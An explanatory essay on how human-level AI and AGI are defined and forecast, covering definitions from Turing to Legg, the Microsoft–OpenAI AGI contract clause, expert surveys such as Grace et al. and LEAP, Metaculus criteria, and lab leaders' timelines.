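# Forecasting human-level AI: defining the target and judging progress from inside the labs

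## The terms, and what a forecast of human-level AI needs

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that matches people across some range of tasks. No one can judge whether a machine qualifies until someone specifies which tasks, which people and what conditions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that is both broad and roughly human-level, though definitions differ. People have tried to forecast such machines since the early years of computing, and companies and governments now use the forecasts in their plans.

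The question matters now because AI has become very capable. In late 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own) often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a solution in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof, and its GPT-6 Astra model then formalized and verified it.

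### Where the terms came from

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" He replaced it with a game, because settling the question by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. Turing forecast that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the person from the machine after five minutes.

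The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came much later, in Gubrud's (1997) *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can do the job of a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a factory or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, because Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people.

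Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. The term spread through a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began editing in about 2002. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he did not love the name but preferred it to the other suggestions. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

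The term "artificial general intelligence" appealed to researchers who felt that their field had strayed from its original goal of building a machine with broad, humanlike abilities. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction to projects that each mastered a single task, such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov.

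Since then the target has moved down in one respect and up in another. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Robots kept struggling with physical objects, and Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI then narrowed to mental tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, quoted in Musser (2026), *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that many people now say AGI when they mean an intelligence well above the human level.

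### The main families of definition

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, list eight definitions in current use. Most of the debate turns on four ideas:

- AI matches human cognition, meaning that it has the whole range of mental abilities that people have, such as memory, reasoning and learning.
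- AI does most of the work that people pay for. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- AI does every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without their help. Researchers who survey AI experts call this high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI.
- AI automates research, either in science generally or in AI itself, where it could speed up its own improvement.

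One machine could meet some of these definitions and fail others. Suppose a system could do anything an educated adult can do with their mind, but cost $10,000 an hour to run. It would match human cognition, but it would not be HLMI, because hiring people would be cheaper. Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI's definition does not specify which tasks count or how many make up "most".

Definitions also differ in whether they compare AI with a typical worker or with the best human professionals in every field, which is a far higher standard.

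Breadth and level are also separate. In Musser's example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Agüera y Arcas emphasizes breadth, and in 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced that AGI was already here. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, does not think even the models of 2026 qualify. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet to learn. Both could be right about what the machines can do, because they use the term AGI differently.

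Forecasters can also seem to disagree because they have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products, and when it has measurable effects on society. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage, and economists usually forecast the last. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

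### The parts of a forecast

A forecast that others can check has four parts: an event, a test that settles whether the event has happened, a date, and a probability. Turing's event was success at the imitation game, his test was the interrogator's rate of correct answers, and his date was about fifty years away. He did not give a probability that machines would pass the test by then. The 70% in his sentence is the test's limit on the interrogator's rate of correct answers.

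Leaving out the test is a bigger problem. Someone might have said in 2023 that there was a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, without saying what would count as AGI. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society points out that neither of them gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Goertzel tried the same model and told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Nobody can say whether the 2023 forecast came true, and more evidence about Astra wouldn't help, because the forecast didn't include a test. The forecaster therefore can't learn anything from the result.

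Microsoft and OpenAI had the same problem, with money at stake. *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, traces the history of their contract, under which the arrival of AGI would change what Microsoft received. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but the panel would still have to apply OpenAI's loose definition. In April 2026 the companies replaced the trigger with fixed dates. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models until 2032, regardless of technical progress.

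A bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known skeptic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, shows what a complete forecast looks like. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks drawn from Marcus's earlier proposals for testing AGI. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks.

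At these stakes, Brundage's side of the bet breaks even when 2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that AI manages eight tasks. That gives *p* = 10/11, or about 91%. On money alone, the bet is good for Brundage only if he thinks the chance of success is higher than that.

In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja makes a narrower forecast, giving a 90% probability that by the end of March 2027 AI agents will succeed at least 50% of the time at software tasks that take people eight hours or more. The forecast is to be judged by the published evaluations of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, or by other public results. As with Turing, the two percentages measure different things. The 50% is the success rate the agents must reach, and the 90% is Khoja's confidence that they will reach it.

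However, a precise definition can leave out part of what people mean by human-level AI. Agents already finish many software tasks of that length, and few people would call this human-level AI by itself. Sarma and colleagues see the same trade-off on forecasting websites such as Metaculus, where users predict the date of AGI. These sites need concrete criteria to close a question, but such criteria describe something narrower than most people's idea of AGI, and therefore easier to reach. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates on such sites earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

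### The vocabulary of testing

A model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces an output. A system is the model plus everything used with it, such as its instructions, memory and access to tools. The harness is the software that connects these parts and lets the model act.

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and fixed scoring, so that researchers can compare systems. For example, the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 places an AI agent in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it must work out the goal without instructions. Scores can depend heavily on the harness. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, and 99.9% with another harness that kept OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the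 next. A forecast that mentions a score therefore has to specify the harness too, or people could disagree in good faith about whether the event has happened.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favor the whole system's score over the bare model's, since people use the whole system. This is a little like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator, and the researchers admit that it is awkward.

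To say that a score is at human level, researchers also need a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. The conditions are easy to get wrong. For example, Burnell and colleagues describe a test of memory for historical events. If the AI system can search the internet, the test no longer measures memory, and the comparison is fair only if the people can search too. The choice of group matters as much, because a system may beat the average adult but lose to a specialist.

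Developers publish many of their results in a system card, a document that comes with a new model and reports the developer's tests and its judgments about risk. It is often the main public record of what the developer found before release.

### Where the line is, and how anyone would know

Forecasting human-level AI raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what a machine has to do to count as human-level. The answer is partly a matter of choice, and some people doubt that any choice can be objective. The second is how anyone would know that a system is close to that level. This depends on evidence, and it stays hard to answer even after everyone has agreed on a definition.

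OpenAI's recent goals show the difference. In autumn 2025 the company set a target of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning AI that could do clearly specified pieces of research while people directed it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had succeeded. The definition and the date were public, but the company chose the measurements and judged the result itself.

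Outsiders will often be in this position, because a new capability probably exists first inside the company that developed it. The company's staff can run tests that nobody else can, and they use the systems in their own work before the public does. They may still fail to recognize human-level AI when they have it. Sarma and colleagues warn that benchmarks can demonstrate narrow skills, but the broad, real-world abilities that matter most may be hard to verify in a laboratory.

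## Whether human level can be an objective threshold

For forecasting, a threshold is objective if informed people who apply it to the same system reach the same verdict, whatever they hope or fear about AI. Critics have several arguments that "human level" can't meet this standard, some much stronger than others.

### Which people

People differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) concludes that "this system performs at the level of a human" therefore has no well-defined reference point. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) finds the same problem in company definitions. Google DeepMind, for instance, refers to AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". "Humans" here could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everyone.

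These readings set very different thresholds. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd notes that the models of early 2026 could already do things most people can't, such as winning gold in the Mathematical Olympiad. He doesn't find this very interesting, because employers hire specialists, not random people. But comparing a machine with specialists is also odd, because no one has the combined skills of a typical surgeon, tax lawyer and translator. A machine could fall short of that combined standard and still have a wider range of skills than anyone alive.

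The argument shows that a forecaster has to name a reference group, but not that every group would be unsuitable. Doctors judge a child's growth against other children of the same age. No particular child is the standard, but two doctors using the same chart will agree on where the child falls.

### Which tasks

Majumdar's main argument concerns tasks. In this account, no system is AGI in itself. It can only be AGI relative to a set of tasks, a distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a way of scoring, and a budget of resources such as time, computing power and tools. One of the requirements is breadth. If someone draws a task at random from the distribution, the system must reach the pass mark *θ* with high probability:

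P(score ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *δ* is the highest failure rate the definition allows. If *δ* is 5%, an AI that fails 2% of the tasks in the mix qualifies. If someone then revises the mix to be 96% old tasks and 4% new tasks that the AI always fails, its failure rate rises to 0.96 × 2% + 4%, or about 5.9%. The AI no longer qualifies, although nothing about it has changed.

Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes to the mix can have this effect, which overstates what the proof shows. If the AI currently fails a share *f* of the tasks, the new tasks must make up more than (*δ* − *f*)/(1 − *f*) of the mix. That is about 3% in the example, and 5% for an AI that never failed before. A small change can therefore have this effect only if the AI's failure rate is already close to *δ*.

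Counting every possible task wouldn't avoid the need to choose among them. Some problems are provably beyond any computer program. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, so one method can be better than others only on a particular range of problems.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, conclude that human intelligence isn't general. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people overlook the tasks outside that range. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given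 enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. If they are right, "general" is a poor name for human-level AI, but one can still ask whether a machine matches people at the things people do.

Majumdar also concludes that predicting a date for AGI is a "category error" unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and the scoring. Forecasters can do this, as Marcus and Brundage did with the ten tasks in their bet. Majumdar further concludes that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible AI, whether it is AGI by examining its code. Examiners can still test a particular AI on a sample of tasks and report a margin of error.

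### Time, tools and cost

A reader commenting on one of Todd's essays about AGI objected that human ability varies enormously with conditions. A mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and more still with mathematical software. Time limits also matter. If an AI writes better code than a professional when both have an hour, but worse code when both have two weeks, two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts by choosing different time limits.

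This objection is the easiest to answer, because testers can state the time limit, the tools and the price. But each combination of conditions gives its own threshold, so a forecast of "human level" becomes a forecast of human level under particular conditions, such as within an hour or two weeks, at a given price.

Some people say the models are already intelligent enough and only lack the right software around them. Todd replies that some of the gaps seem to be in the models themselves. Even if only the software were missing, AGI wouldn't exist until someone had built that software.

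### Uneven abilities

The policy researcher Helen Toner argues that even if everyone specifies their terms, AI could meet the various definitions of AGI at very different times. This is because AI abilities are jagged, meaning far above the human level at some tasks and far below it at others. It once seemed possible that AI would progress smoothly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, or from preschooler to PhD graduate. A machine would then have met all the usual definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly have mattered.

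Toner compares AGI to a cloud of related ideas. When AI was still far from the cloud, people could point at it and understand one another. The best systems are now inside it, so they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Serious people claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others said it was still a decade or more away.

Todd's description of the models of early 2026 shows how widely their abilities varied. They knew more languages than any human and could finish coding tasks that take several hours. But Todd judged them worse than almost all people at managing anything that lasts more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They were also poor at piloting a drone, running a vending machine while someone tried to scam them, and learning from experience over more than about a week. Todd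 also listed original research as a weakness, but that judgment was soon out of date, because AI solved famous open problems in mathematics within the year.

This objection is stronger than the others because careful definitions don't remove it. They produce several clear thresholds that may be years apart, so "human level" no longer refers to one moment. Toner therefore recommends forecasting whichever milestone is supposed to change the world, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

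### A definition that leaves people out

Another way to look for objectivity is to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter attempted this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

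Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Simple environments therefore count for more. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

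Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the weights make an agent's score depend almost entirely on how it does in the simpler environments, even though almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits.

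The formula also doesn't define a human level. It gives every agent a score, and a person's score would be just another point on the scale. To set a threshold, someone would have to choose a person and work out their score, which again raises the question of which people to use. Nobody could calculate that score exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that computation can only approach the measure in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

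Even the ranking of agents depends on the choice of programming language, or more exactly of reference machine, because that choice determines how long a program is. Suppose one agent earns full reward in environment A and nothing in environment B, and a second agent does the opposite. If A's program is 10 bits long on one reference machine and B's is 20, the first agent scores about a thousand times higher. On another machine the lengths are swapped, which reverses the ranking.

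A mathematical theorem limits how much program lengths can change between any two machines. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why this is enough for prediction but not for action. A system that predicts a sequence makes only a limited number of extra errors if it starts with a badly chosen machine, but for an agent that acts, a bad choice can have drastic consequences. One could insist on a "natural" machine, such as one that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

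In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter later showed how serious the problem is, concluding that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the reference machine. In Majumdar's terms, the weights are one more distribution over tasks, so choosing a machine implicitly chooses the tasks.

### Drawing the line by agreement

A threshold can be objective even if it is a convention. Many countries treat people as adults at 18. They could have picked 17 or 19, but whether someone has turned 18 is a matter of fact. Human level could work the same way if people wrote down the tasks, the comparison group and the conditions before the results came in. Enough people would also have to accept the same version, and so far they haven't.

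Todd argues that AI with narrower abilities than ours remains a tool that makes workers more productive, whereas AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like a large addition to the workforce, with very different effects on growth and on human control. This is a reason to put the threshold somewhere near human level, though it doesn't determine exactly where.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Meredith Ringel Morris and Legg, replaced the single line with grades in their 2023 paper "Levels of AGI". They rate a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how many tasks it does that well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarize the upper grades:

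| Grade | Performance required across most tasks |
|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A system can earn a high grade in just one field. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI". General systems from about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the grade below "Competent", and Todd reports that a 2025 update of the paper left them there.

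The grades specify which people a system is compared with, and they let someone report progress without announcing that AGI has arrived. The framework covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as planning and judging one's own work, but Fletcher and Khan point out that it doesn't settle which tasks count or how to sample them. It also divides generality more coarsely than performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the framework for treating a system as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

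Legg has also suggested a lower bar, "minimal AGI", which he uses as the event in his own forecasts. He defines it as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks that people can typically do. The machine doesn't need to match the best scientists or composers, but one that excels at mathematics and can't organize a bathroom renovation would not qualify. Meeting the bar therefore depends on the machine's weakest abilities at these tasks. The bar is clearer than "human level", although someone still has to specify what people can typically do and how reliably.

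### Whether AI has already crossed the line

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argued in a February 2026 *Nature* comment that AI already has human-level intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their argument alongside replies from philosophers.

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can recognize clear cases without one. For example, people have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. We judge other people by their behavior and conversation, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. By that standard, they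 say, current language models provide more evidence of general intelligence than we usually ask of a person.

They also argue that several supposed requirements are unfair. Language models don't set their own goals, but neither would an oracle that answered every question correctly, and we would still call it intelligent. Models need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Models lack bodies, but we would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it talked to us by radio.

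Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues shift their standard during the argument. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics mention human abilities such as motor control, they call that human-centered bias. The alien might be intelligent without meeting their definition. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that the claim depends on redefining what AGI has historically meant.

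The philosopher Tim Maudlin has a different objection. An enormous table of stored answers could in principle handle any typed conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin thinks we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they produce their answers in roughly the way we do, and we don't know this about a computer. This is a serious objection to treating behavior as proof of intelligence. It matters less for a forecast about which tasks machines will be able to do, which can come true however the machines work.

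Todd says we don't yet have AGI. Chen and colleagues disagree, but only partly about the facts. Both sides accept that the models were superhuman in some ways and weak in others. Todd asks whether they matched skilled people at most mental tasks, including managing a project for weeks, while Chen and colleagues ask whether they had enough breadth and depth to belong in the same category as people. But Todd has the better case for early 2026 even on Chen and colleagues' own opening definition, because a system that is worse than almost everyone at long projects, and at learning over weeks, doesn't do "almost all" the mental tasks that people do.

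In *Winter Garden*, the novelist Robin Sloan imagines showing the models of 2026 to the researchers who wrote an early paper on OpenAI's language models, and is certain they would have called the models AGI. If so, some people's threshold for AGI has moved since then, and a forecast that relies on the word alone will change in meaning whenever the threshold moves.

### A contract that needed an answer

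Microsoft and OpenAI needed a definition of AGI because, under their original deal, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract copied the charter's standard of "most economically valuable work" almost word for word.

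Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". Microsoft agreed to it anyway because it was so far behind in AI. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. Because the definition was vague, one narrow skill might have been enough to end Microsoft's rights.

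*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a numerical threshold for AGI. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Profits don't measure whether a system is human-level, though accountants can count them, which makes this threshold look more objective than the charter's wording. A narrow product could earn $100 billion, and a human-level system could earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The reported wording also concerns the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone might still have had to judge whether a system had that ability before the money came in. Fletcher and Khan add that a threshold in a contract changes both companies' incentives, and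 may reward delay or ambiguity about what the systems can do.

In October 2025, the final decision on whether AGI had been reached passed from OpenAI to an independent panel. Under the terms described in Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. However, Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032, even for models developed after AGI. The companies had therefore made less depend on the definition even before they abandoned it. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

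Two months later they replaced the trigger with fixed dates. The terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 also made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and capped OpenAI's total payments. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the clause is gone.

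## Surveys and forecasts, and how wording moves the date

Microsoft and OpenAI replaced their definition with fixed dates. Forecasters can't do that, because they are trying to predict the date. Their questions need a definition, and its wording can move the answer by decades.

### How a survey produces a date

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One of the main questions was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would use it. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

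Grace and colleagues asked each person for three estimates instead of a single date. They gave half the respondents probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked in how many years the chance of HLMI would reach each one. They gave the other half fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the chance of HLMI within each.

The researchers then fitted a curve, the cumulative gamma distribution, to each person's three points. Only two numbers control the curve's shape, so it usually passes near the points rather than exactly through them. It starts at zero today and always rises toward 100%, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never come.

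The last step is to average the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to HLMI by year *t*, the forecast of all *n* respondents together is

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

and the headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 40% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2040, even though two of the three think HLMI probably won't exist by then.

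In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but answers differed greatly by question format. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, in about 2040. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Grace and colleagues had assigned the formats at random, so the format itself probably caused the difference. They don't know which format is more accurate and gave both equal weight, so the 2047 date is partly a compromise between the two.

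### Two dates for nearly the same event

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. This question, too, was about feasibility rather than adoption.

| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

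These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the respondents put it 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Respondents to the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put full automation 122 years away.

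Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only people who got the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. The people who forecast full automation had also just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not. Some people may have included physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

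Whatever the cause, the gap suggests that most respondents had no settled date for human-level AI and worked one out when they saw the question. Different questions led them to imagine different things. "Every task" is so abstract that many may have pictured something smaller, such as everything people do at a desk. If so, 2047 is a forecast of something easier than HLMI. Equally, 2116 could be a forecast of something harder than full automation as Grace and colleagues defined it. Neither can be quoted as the date when AI researchers expect human-level AI without also quoting the question they were asked.

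Changes over time are more informative, as long as the wording stays the same. The 50% date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey, which also gave 2060. In the 2023 survey, the HLMI date was 13 years earlier than in 2022, and the date for full automation was 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys. Grace and colleagues also recruited from more conferences and journals in 2023 than before, but this doesn't seem to have made much difference to the dates.

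### A panel that votes on AGI

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Newer expert forecasts come from a smaller group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

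The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. It defined AGI in unusual detail, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

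The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so reporting it as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would not reach 50% until some years later.

This target is easier than HLMI in most respects. It leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the AI cost more than a person. Yet the panel, answering after almost three more years of rapid progress, gave a slightly later date than researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The most likely explanation is that different people were answering a different kind of question, so we can learn little about AI by comparing the two dates.

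The LEAP question also asks panelists to predict a vote, so they have to forecast both what AI will be able to do and how strictly the other panelists will judge it. An earlier LEAP question was even more confusing, because it asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute first presented the answers as the chances of each scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, it later corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. That is very different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because a panelist who was sure of a 23% share would also be sure that the rapid scenario would not win a majority.

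Even the number format can greatly change a forecast. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the form asked for "1 in X" and listed the odds of some other events for comparison, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

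### What would settle a Metaculus question

Forecasting sites avoid votes of this kind by listing concrete criteria. One of the best-known examples is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Matthew Barnett (2020) wrote and about 1,900 people have answered. Manifold's copy of the question gives the full criteria. A single system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
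- control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

The system also has to be "unified", which rules out four separate programs under one name. For example, it must be able to describe its progress while it builds the car.

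The question was still open in November 2026, so no system had been accepted as meeting all four criteria. Current models would probably pass the exam and the programming test, which leaves the robot and the Turing test. Since a system must meet every criterion, the forecast date depends on whichever is met last, and that may have more to do with robot dexterity than with reasoning.

The median forecast on Metaculus has also moved back and forth. It was April 2030 when the question had about 1,500 forecasters, 2033 by October 2025, and April 2030 again in late 2026.

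Metaculus also has an easier version of Barnett's question, which Anthony (2020) posted a few months earlier as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, thought models had met three of the easier version's four criteria: a weak Turing test, a set of puzzles about ambiguous sentences, and a good score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. By his count, the only one left was playing a classic Atari video game.

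Barnett's question could close without anyone thinking that AGI has arrived. A public demonstration of all four abilities would settle it, as would a credible statement by a developer that its system has them, or a majority vote by Barnett and two experts of his choice. None of this requires the system to run a business or learn a new job. A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not be comfortable calling the system that settles the question AGI, though only seven people had traded.

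Greg Brockman of OpenAI has already said that he thinks AGI is here. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He did not claim that Astra can build a model Ferrari, which the Metaculus question requires, and that question stayed open.

### Dates from company leaders

The earliest dates mostly come from people who run AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, adding, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), compares this with his earlier statements. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take a year.

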